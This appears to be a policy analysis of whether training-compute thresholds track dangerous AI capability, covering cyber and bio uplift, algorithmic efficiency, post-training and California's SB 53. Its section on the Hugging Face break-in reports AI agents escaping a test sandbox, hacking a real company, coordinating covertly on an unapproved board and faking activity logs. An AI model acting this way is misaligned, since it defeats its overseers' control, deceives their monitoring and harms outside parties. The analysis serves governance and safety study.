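Cyber evaluators have mostly tested models by themselves, which shows little about what an untrained person can do with one. The strongest biology evidence, by contrast, comes from Active Site's comparison of beginners who had models with beginners who didn't.

A few real cases suggest that AI models help beginners. Anthropic's August 2025 report also described someone in Britain selling ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Based on the seller's conversations with Claude, Anthropic thought this person could not have written working ransomware without it. The conversations are useful evidence of what the seller didn't know, but the seller might have found the same help elsewhere or hired someone.

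*AI Hacking Incidents* also lists two Japanese cases from early 2025 in which teenagers may have used AI to help write attack programs. It grades both as only suspected.

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the following year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, so it has a reason to issue such warnings, but the prediction is plausible. A person needs to know less if an agent can carry out an attack from a short instruction. A beginner using a hacking agent also doesn't have to carry out the model's advice by hand, as a beginner in biology still does.

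Beginners still have to get access to a capable model, choose targets, avoid the police and turn stolen data into money. Several of the hackers Fagerland watched had failed to hide their own systems, and their agents did not prevent this mistake.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. Models that are better at finding flaws could therefore make software safer, especially if defenders get them first. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders that early access.

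Mythos Preview seems to have helped organisations find flaws in their own software. Epoch found that 21 organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April 2026, the month they got the model, than their monthly average for 2025. In May, they disclosed 262% more than that average. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

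Epoch did not credit all of this to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and organisations that spend far more on looking for flaws will find more, even with an older model. The startup AISLE said that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

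If so, finding flaws may not require the largest or newest models, and attackers may already have had much of that ability before April 2026. The advance in exploit development helps them further by shortening the time between learning about a flaw and being able to use it.

Defenders also have more to do after a flaw becomes known. Someone has to write and test a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. In October 2026, researchers using AI models found two flaws, both about ten years old, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said at first that it had seen no attacks using them. Five days later it confirmed that attacks were under way and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems (Lake 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*).

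In that case AI helped defenders find the flaws, but the disclosure also told attackers where to look. Keeping quiet would have left the websites open to anyone who found the flaws independently, and AI has made such discoveries more likely. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit but has not sped up defenders' work. He and other experts think this imbalance may be temporary, because AI could eventually install patches automatically without disrupting websites.

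Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help, but it refused, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Developers can reduce this problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but this mostly helps large organisations with their own security teams. A small online shop has to wait for someone else to write a patch, and then has to notice that the patch needs installing.

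## Testing whether training compute tracks dangerous capability

A compute threshold works as a filter only if the models that could do the most harm are usually the ones trained with the most compute. This is usually true of models that one developer trains by similar methods at about the same time. It holds much less reliably across models that differ in year, developer or post-training.

### What more compute buys

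The best-established link is between compute and loss, a model's prediction error. Suppose a model reads a text of *n* tokens and gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes at position *i*. Its loss is:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of about 0.99, and at 47% its loss would be about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those are roughly the losses of GPT-3.5 and of a 2026 model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the ability to predict tokens is the main source of a model's intelligence and that most other techniques only harness it.

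*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper behind the 6ND rule, found that loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/C^0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. The exponent varies with the data and the training method, but the curve is smooth and has no jump at 10^26 FLOP. By this formula, a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP would have a loss only about 1% higher than one trained the same way with 1.1 × 10^26.

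Models with lower loss are usually more capable. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on roughly the same data. On a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 33%, the 70-billion model 47% and the 405-billion model 51%. The gap might have been wider if Meta had not used the largest model to improve the smaller ones.

Particular abilities are harder to predict from compute than loss is. On a task with many steps, such as AISI's simulated network attacks, a small, steady improvement can turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does. A regulator who knew exactly how compute affects loss would still not know how much compute would produce that change.

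### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure this improvement, by how much less compute it takes to reach the same capability or by how much more capability the same compute produces. The first measure is more useful for judging a threshold, because it shows how soon a capability that first appeared above the threshold will be available below it.

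Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

Take a capability that at first needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Eight months later it needs 10^26, and from then on a developer using the best methods can produce it without crossing the American threshold. In general, if a capability first needs C₀ and the threshold is T, the time until the two are equal is:

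t = 8 months × log₂(C₀/T)

For the European threshold of 10^25, C₀/T is 20, so the compute needed for the capability stays above the threshold for about 35 months. This time depends on the logarithm of C₀/T, so lowering a threshold tenfold always adds about 27 months at this rate.

Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that nearly all the evidence points to a fall of several times a year, and possibly tenfold or more. It also warns that the estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change the answer nearly tenfold. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

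| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a 2 × 10^26 capability to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 52 months |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 35 months |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 20 months |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 16 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 9 months |

The 60-fold figure measures something broader than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who looked at how well models predict text. MIRI's analysis compares finished models on a set of benchmarks and identifies the one that reached each score with the least compute, so the figure includes gains from post-training, from copying larger models and perhaps from preparing for the tests. The average also depends on how the author weighted each score level. In the comments on LessWrong, the author prefers the median as more robust, and the discussion mentions several score levels at which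 the compute needed fell about 16- to 26-fold a year.

Regulators have good reason to care about this broader measure, since people misuse finished models. But it measures how quickly followers can match an ability that someone else has already produced. That doesn't mean the first developer to reach a new ability could have done so with a sixtieth of the compute by waiting a year.

The steady halving is also partly a result of averaging. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many of the past decade's innovations and found that very few of them produced most of the gain. The change from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. The next such advance might come in a month or in five years,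 so the eight-month figure is a poor guide to any particular year.

The same paper found that algorithmic innovations save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. All the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8 for very small models, at around 10^15 FLOP, and by an estimated factor of about 3,360 for large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that might have the same effect as doubling the compute at 10^15 FLOP and multiplying it by a thousand at 10^25. If most advances work like this, a group with very little compute gains much less from them than the headline rates suggest. However, the thresholds are set at the scale of large training runs, where the gains are greatest.

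Cheaper chips lower the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3 times a year, and rounds Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency gains to 3 times a year. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a capability that needs 2 × 10^26 would cost $140 million in chips today. At these rates, it would cost about $36 million after one year and $9 million after two.

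### Post-training and Kaplan's figures

Post-training can widen the gap between compute and ability much faster, because developers can apply it to existing models. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. A model pretrained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one pretrained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP without those techniques.

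Jared Kaplan's December 2026 article contains the best public evidence on this from inside the leading companies. Besides loss, it gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes as combining many benchmarks into one scale. The method allows for some benchmarks being harder than others, so developers can place models on the scale even if they have not all taken the same tests, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. 机器之心 reports these figures from the article:

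| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so a Claude loss can't be compared with a GPT loss. Within each company, though, scores did not track loss. The three Sonnets had nearly equal loss, yet the last scored over 10 points more than the first. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

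The best models' scores on Epoch's original index have been rising by about 16.6 points a year. If scores on Anthropic's version rise at a similar rate, the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 represents about nine months of progress at the frontier. This conversion is rough. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that the spacing of such an index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, so a 10-point gain may mean more at one part of the scale than at another.

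Kaplan's figures can't by themselves show that a compute threshold fails, because loss is not the same as compute. Two models can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute if one developer has better data or methods. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, whose compute California's SB 53 counts. If OpenAI used a great deal of compute to turn a model like GPT-4o into o3, then o3's higher score came with more training compute, and a threshold based on total compute would partly reflect the improvement.

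Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025). If that description covered all its training, the Sonnets' whole 10-point gain happened below the American threshold. GPT-4.5 and o3 came from the same company within months of each other, so GPT-4.5's lower loss probably did reflect more pretraining compute. A regulator who ranked the two by pretraining compute, as Heim and Koessler had recommended, would probably have put GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

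The link is unstable in Kaplan's newer figures. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by only 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, and the index rose by 4.8 points.

OpenAI's history is similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that their organisation, the evaluator METR, found no comparable acceleration in the capability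 index. The loss measurements may also be unreliable, because OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code, and newer models may have trained on more code than older ones.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the same effect in open-weight models, which outsiders can inspect. It used pretraining loss and release date to predict the scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on Epoch's index. For a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining. Measuring loss on web text instead of code made little difference, which answers one doubt about OpenAI's figures, at least for these models.

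The timing of faster progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, when developers were starting to build reasoning models and use more reinforcement learning. Training compute for the largest models had been growing four- or fivefold a year for much longer.

### Computation after training

A model can also achieve more with more inference compute, without changing its position relative to a threshold. Early in the development of reasoning models, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this would be hard to address with laws based on pretraining scale.

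While developing its R1 reasoning model, for example, DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3's pretrained model. This raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to more than 70%. Having the model answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer raised the score to 86.7% without further training.

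An attacker would need only a tiny fraction of the computation used in training to apply such methods. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated network attack. At about 2 operations per active parameter per token, a model with 40 billion active parameters would need about 8 × 10^18 FLOP to use them all. That is a millionth of the compute for a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate leaves out some computation for long texts, but even a hundred full-length attempts would use a negligible share of the training total.

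Extra inference helps most when an attacker can tell quickly which attempt worked. In hacking, an attempt either gains access or doesn't, so a model can try again immediately. A biological experiment can take days or weeks, and someone has to do the physical work each time. A model can still reason for longer about a biological question, but running 64 laboratory procedures is harder than generating 64 answers.

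Inference is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling prices of open-weight models, which many companies compete to run, to estimate how quickly inference is becoming more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports this gain as around threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. At that rate, an $85 attempt at AISI's network attack would cost about $28 a year later if hardware prices stayed the same.

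### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student imitates worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error, which can save a great deal of compute.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with about 800,000 examples. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples scored 47.0%. Assuming 10,000 tokens per example, training the student on all the examples once would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for R1.

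Another company had already used considerable compute to pretrain the student model. Distillation then greatly improved it while adding almost nothing to its training compute total, unless the law also counts the compute used to train the teacher.

Mathematics is well suited to distillation because a developer can check the teacher model's answers and discard the wrong ones. Distilling dangerous knowledge would be harder if the teacher model's safeguards blocked requests for it. Safeguards are less likely to stop someone from distilling general skills such as programming and planning, which are also useful in cyberattacks. However, distillation requires an existing teacher model, so it mainly explains how later developers catch up.

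### How far small models reach

Open-weight models below 10^25 FLOP are the clearest test, because outsiders can often calculate their compute and run the models themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve with it. OpenAI reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this version still did worse than o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold in both areas.

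Less than a year later, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High, on AISI's narrow cyber tasks but not on its simulated networks. Z.ai's published figures for the earlier GLM-5, 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, imply about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. If GLM-5.2 is GLM-5 with further training, its total may still be below 10^25 FLOP, depending on how much reinforcement learning Z.ai added. Its performance on the narrow tasks is good evidence that models with modest pretraining can acquire individual hacking skills. Its weaker performance on the simulated networks suggests that larger models keep more of an advantage in attacks with many steps.

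The relationship is weaker still for models that specialise in biology, for which Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from DNA instead of ordinary text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, most of them single letters of DNA. The 6ND rule gives:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

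That is 22 times the former biological threshold but less than a quarter of the European threshold for general-purpose models. A version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, comes to about 1.0 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly the former biological threshold. The original Evo, also with 7 billion parameters, used about a tenth as much compute. In 2025 researchers fine-tuned versions of these 7-billion-parameter models to propose genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. So a model near or below the former threshold could already help experts with a laboratory do real biological design.

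Data can matter more than compute here. The Evo 2 team left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on them. A model trained with the same compute on a different selection of genomes could be more dangerous, and no compute threshold would distinguish the two. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that greatly improved protein structure prediction, used only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP because its designers knew a great deal about the problem and had good data.

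These specialised models mainly help people who already know what to ask for and can test the results. None of them can explain a procedure to a beginner or plan an operation. Their compute figures therefore aren't directly comparable with a chatbot's. A sequence model trained with 10^24 FLOP may be very powerful in its narrow field, while a language model trained with the same amount is ordinary.

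### Persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion have separated the effects of scale and post-training more cleanly than any public experiment on weapons. The developers' thresholds discussed earlier don't cover persuasion, but researchers can measure it safely on thousands of people, with models of many sizes.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about political issues and measured how far their opinions moved. Larger models were more persuasive, and ten times the training compute was associated with about 1.6 percentage points more opinion change. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. With such training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, became about as persuasive as a 2024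 version of GPT-4o.

The lesson probably applies only partly to help with attacks. A model can become more persuasive by changing how it presents what it knows, and the models in this study did so mostly by making more factual claims, which were also less accurate. Someone planning a difficult attack needs accurate claims. Post-training may therefore improve a small model less at virology than at persuasion, though the Sonnet figures show that it can also raise scores on tests with correct answers. The study still shows that a developer can greatly improve a particular ability by training for it, without a correspondingly large increase in compute.

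### Hooker's critique and the case for watching large developers

Sara Hooker, who headed the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, made many of these points in a July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon stop identifying the right models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, lists better data, post-training, distillation and new model designs as ways to make models more capable without a matching increase in compute. It also notes that a model's risk depends on its safeguards and how people deploy it, which compute can't measure. Cohere develops language models, so it had an interest in how governments regulated them, but anyone can check the technical argument.

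Some of Cohere's examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameter counts instead of training compute. Cohere points out that an 8-billion-parameter model beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But BLOOM trained on only about 366 billion tokens, so it used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Llama 3 8B. The comparison between Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B is more convincing because Falcon used about five times as much compute and still did worse. However, Falcon came out several months earlier and was probably not an efficient use of compute even then. The examples show that rankings by compute can be wrong across developers and generations, but not that a developer could have used the same methods with less compute and got a model as good as Llama 3.

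Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They argued that a threshold is only a first filter, and that efficiency improves gradually enough for regulators to adjust it. Their reply answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure, but it is weaker against the complaint about speed, particularly if a capability that once required compute above the threshold can be achieved below it a few months later.

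Pilz, Heim and Brown made a stronger counter-argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, first published in November 2023, before Hooker's essay. They distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach any given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has. Because the largest developers benefit from the performance effect too, they tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

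Suppose one developer trains with 10^27 FLOP and another with 5 × 10^25, and a new method makes both runs three times as effective. The larger developer still has 20 times the effective compute. If nothing else changes, the smaller developer needs a 20-fold improvement in efficiency to reach the larger one's present level. That takes about 35 months at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, or 9 months at MIRI's. In the meantime, a government that watches the larger developer can learn what capabilities are coming and prepare for them.

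The argument has two weak points. Methods don't spread evenly, and a developer that keeps a good one secret can overtake a rival with more compute. Large developers also don't necessarily use their compute on a single large run, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models shows. But Anthropic still uses a very large amount of compute, and Kaplan thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research. So Pilz, Heim and Brown may be right that the biggest investors in compute reach new capabilities first, even if training compute no longer shows which of their models have them.

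## Checking the thresholds against models judged dangerous

Outsiders have trouble checking how well a compute threshold works because developers publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities much more often than the training compute of the models they tested. The table lists public findings about dangerous capability, including some reassuring ones, alongside what outsiders know about each model's compute.

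| Model | Date of finding | Public finding | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | OpenAI found at most mild uplift in biology | 2.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3 safeguards | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 (Epoch AI, speculative) | Yes | Unknown |
| o3 | June 2025 | OpenAI judged it below High | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
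| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High for biology, as a precaution | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | Weaker than o3 even after OpenAI fine-tuned it for misuse | About 5 × 10^24 (MIRI) | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | Completed neither of AISI's simulated network attacks | Undisclosed; Nesov guesses below 10^26 | Unknown | Unknown, probably no |
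| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High for cyber, as a precaution | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic restricted access; it completed both of AISI's simulated attacks | Undisclosed; outside guesses of about 10^27 | Unknown, probably yes | Unknown, probably yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Completed one of AISI's two simulated attacks | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
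| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow tasks but not on its simulated networks | About 7 × 10^24 for GLM-5's pretraining; later training undisclosed | Unknown | Probably no |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic treated them as able to help significantly with known biological and chemical weapons, but not new ones | Undisclosed | Unknown, probably yes | Unknown, probably yes |
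| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic found limited uplift | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Same judgement as Mythos 5 | Undisclosed; Nesov thinks possibly below 10^26 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Same judgement as Mythos 5 | Undisclosed | Unknown, probably yes | Unknown, probably yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High for biology and found it Critical for cyber | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

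None of the models that a developer treated as dangerous has an official compute figure. The models with the firmest figures are GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120B, and OpenAI's findings about both were reassuring. The table therefore doesn't confirm that the thresholds missed a dangerous model, or that any dangerous model was above 10^26.

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP fits this evidence better. Epoch's entire estimated range for Claude Opus 4's training compute is above it, and the Mythos models are probably far above it. GLM-5.2 is the most likely exception, but the evidence that it is dangerous is indirect. It matched GPT-5.3-Codex on some tests, and OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it met the High threshold.

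The table also leaves out every model that nobody tested. The largest developers test their models whether or not a law requires it. A smaller company might not, and its model could give an attacker real help without appearing in a table like this one, so the public record probably undercounts the dangerous models that the thresholds miss.

### What "most Claude models" leaves open

McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP could be true even if the most dangerous ones used more. Counting each pair of Mythos and Fable models as one, the year's releases include these eleven: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, and Haiku 5.5. If all four Mythos models and Opus 5.5 were above the threshold, which is roughly how Nesov reads the statement, six of the eleven would still be below it, but every Mythos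 model would be a frontier model under California law.

McCandlish also said that some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier, but that doesn't make them dangerous. Opus 4.6 could have been the best available model at several tasks when Anthropic released it, but it never completed either of AISI's simulated attacks.

The most important unknown is whether Claude Opus 5 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic treats it, like Mythos 5, as able to help people significantly with known weapons. In a comment on backslashN's post, Nesov suggests that Opus 5 could be a version of Opus 5.5 taken from partway through training, and that it could have used less compute than Opus 4.8. He is guessing, but Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much compute it used to train Opus 5.

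Nesov also considers how better training methods would change the compute needed to match Fable 5. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods available later in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, an equally capable new model would need about 10^26 FLOP. The American threshold could then miss the new model even if it covered Fable 5, the first model with these capabilities.

A model can fall outside the law and still be tested thoroughly. If Opus 5 is below 10^26, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report on it. Anthropic assessed the model anyway, but could have chosen not to.

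### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a message board OpenAI had not approved.

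The agents first used a software flaw to get unauthorized internet access. About 1,200 of them found the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Some faked parts of their activity logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and Cotra said they kept coordinating after finding the answers to the test.

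The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. Their account is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why nobody stopped them.

The break-in is strong evidence of capability because Hugging Face is a real company and no person was directing the attack, whereas AISI's practice networks had no active defenders. But it is only indirect evidence of uplift, since it was a loss of control rather than a criminal using a model. The agents could presumably do the same for someone who wanted them to. Hundreds of agents working for days also use a lot of inference compute, which training thresholds don't count.

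The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI research prototype, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model, so either could be above or below 10^26.

### Why SB 53's reporting duty did not apply

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He did not say which threshold. He might have meant the compute figure or the seriousness of the harm. The law also might not have applied to the models, because OpenAI was still testing them.

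The bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), makes it possible to check each explanation. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No, since nobody reported a death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage | No, since the reported harm was nowhere near this |
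| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No, since nobody reported a death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

Every category except deception requires death, injury or enormous damage. The break-in would not have been reportable under any of those, however much compute OpenAI had used. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but legislators responded to opponents' objections by limiting some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

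The compute threshold could have mattered only in the deception category. The agents wrote each other secret messages and faked logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking at the time, but SB 53 exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. A lawyer could argue that the exemption didn't apply and that the agents had shown a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would then have had to report the incident if the models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models below that threshold, SB 53 encourages reporting but doesn't require it.

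The models' unreleased status is a weaker explanation. SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to cover whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model, so legislators clearly expected some reports about models that the public couldn't use. OpenAI still asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants reportable incidents to include conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. This rule would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring that anyone be hurt.

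The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. That answer is about the type of incident rather than the size of the model. SB 53 also didn't cover similar break-outs at Anthropic and Meta, or a case in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. All the models involved might have been below the 10^26 threshold, but a simpler explanation is that the law's definition of an incident requires serious harm.

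According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He was probably drawing on a review that California's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November 2026. The review followed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September after AI agents had defeated several companies' security measures. This review is separate from the Department of Technology's review of SB 53's definitions, which is due by 1 January.

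According to the Governor of California's announcement of the November review, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It also recommends that companies report a wider range of incidents. Lowering the compute threshold would not by itself widen that range, because a break-in that injured nobody would usually still fall outside the definition of a reportable incident. A week earlier, Ziosi and colleagues also thought California needed to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents.

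McCandlish's explanation works better for the duties meant to prevent incidents. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments. The Hugging Face problem closely matches the risk these duties address, but the duties cover only frontier models. If GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype were below 10^26, OpenAI did not have to address them in either document.

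### Newsom's veto argument and the reply

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by compute alone.

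The California legislature did acknowledge his worry in SB 53. One of the law's opening findings, in the text on ETO Agora's *California SB 53* (2025) page, is that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The legislature said it might then need to pass another law.

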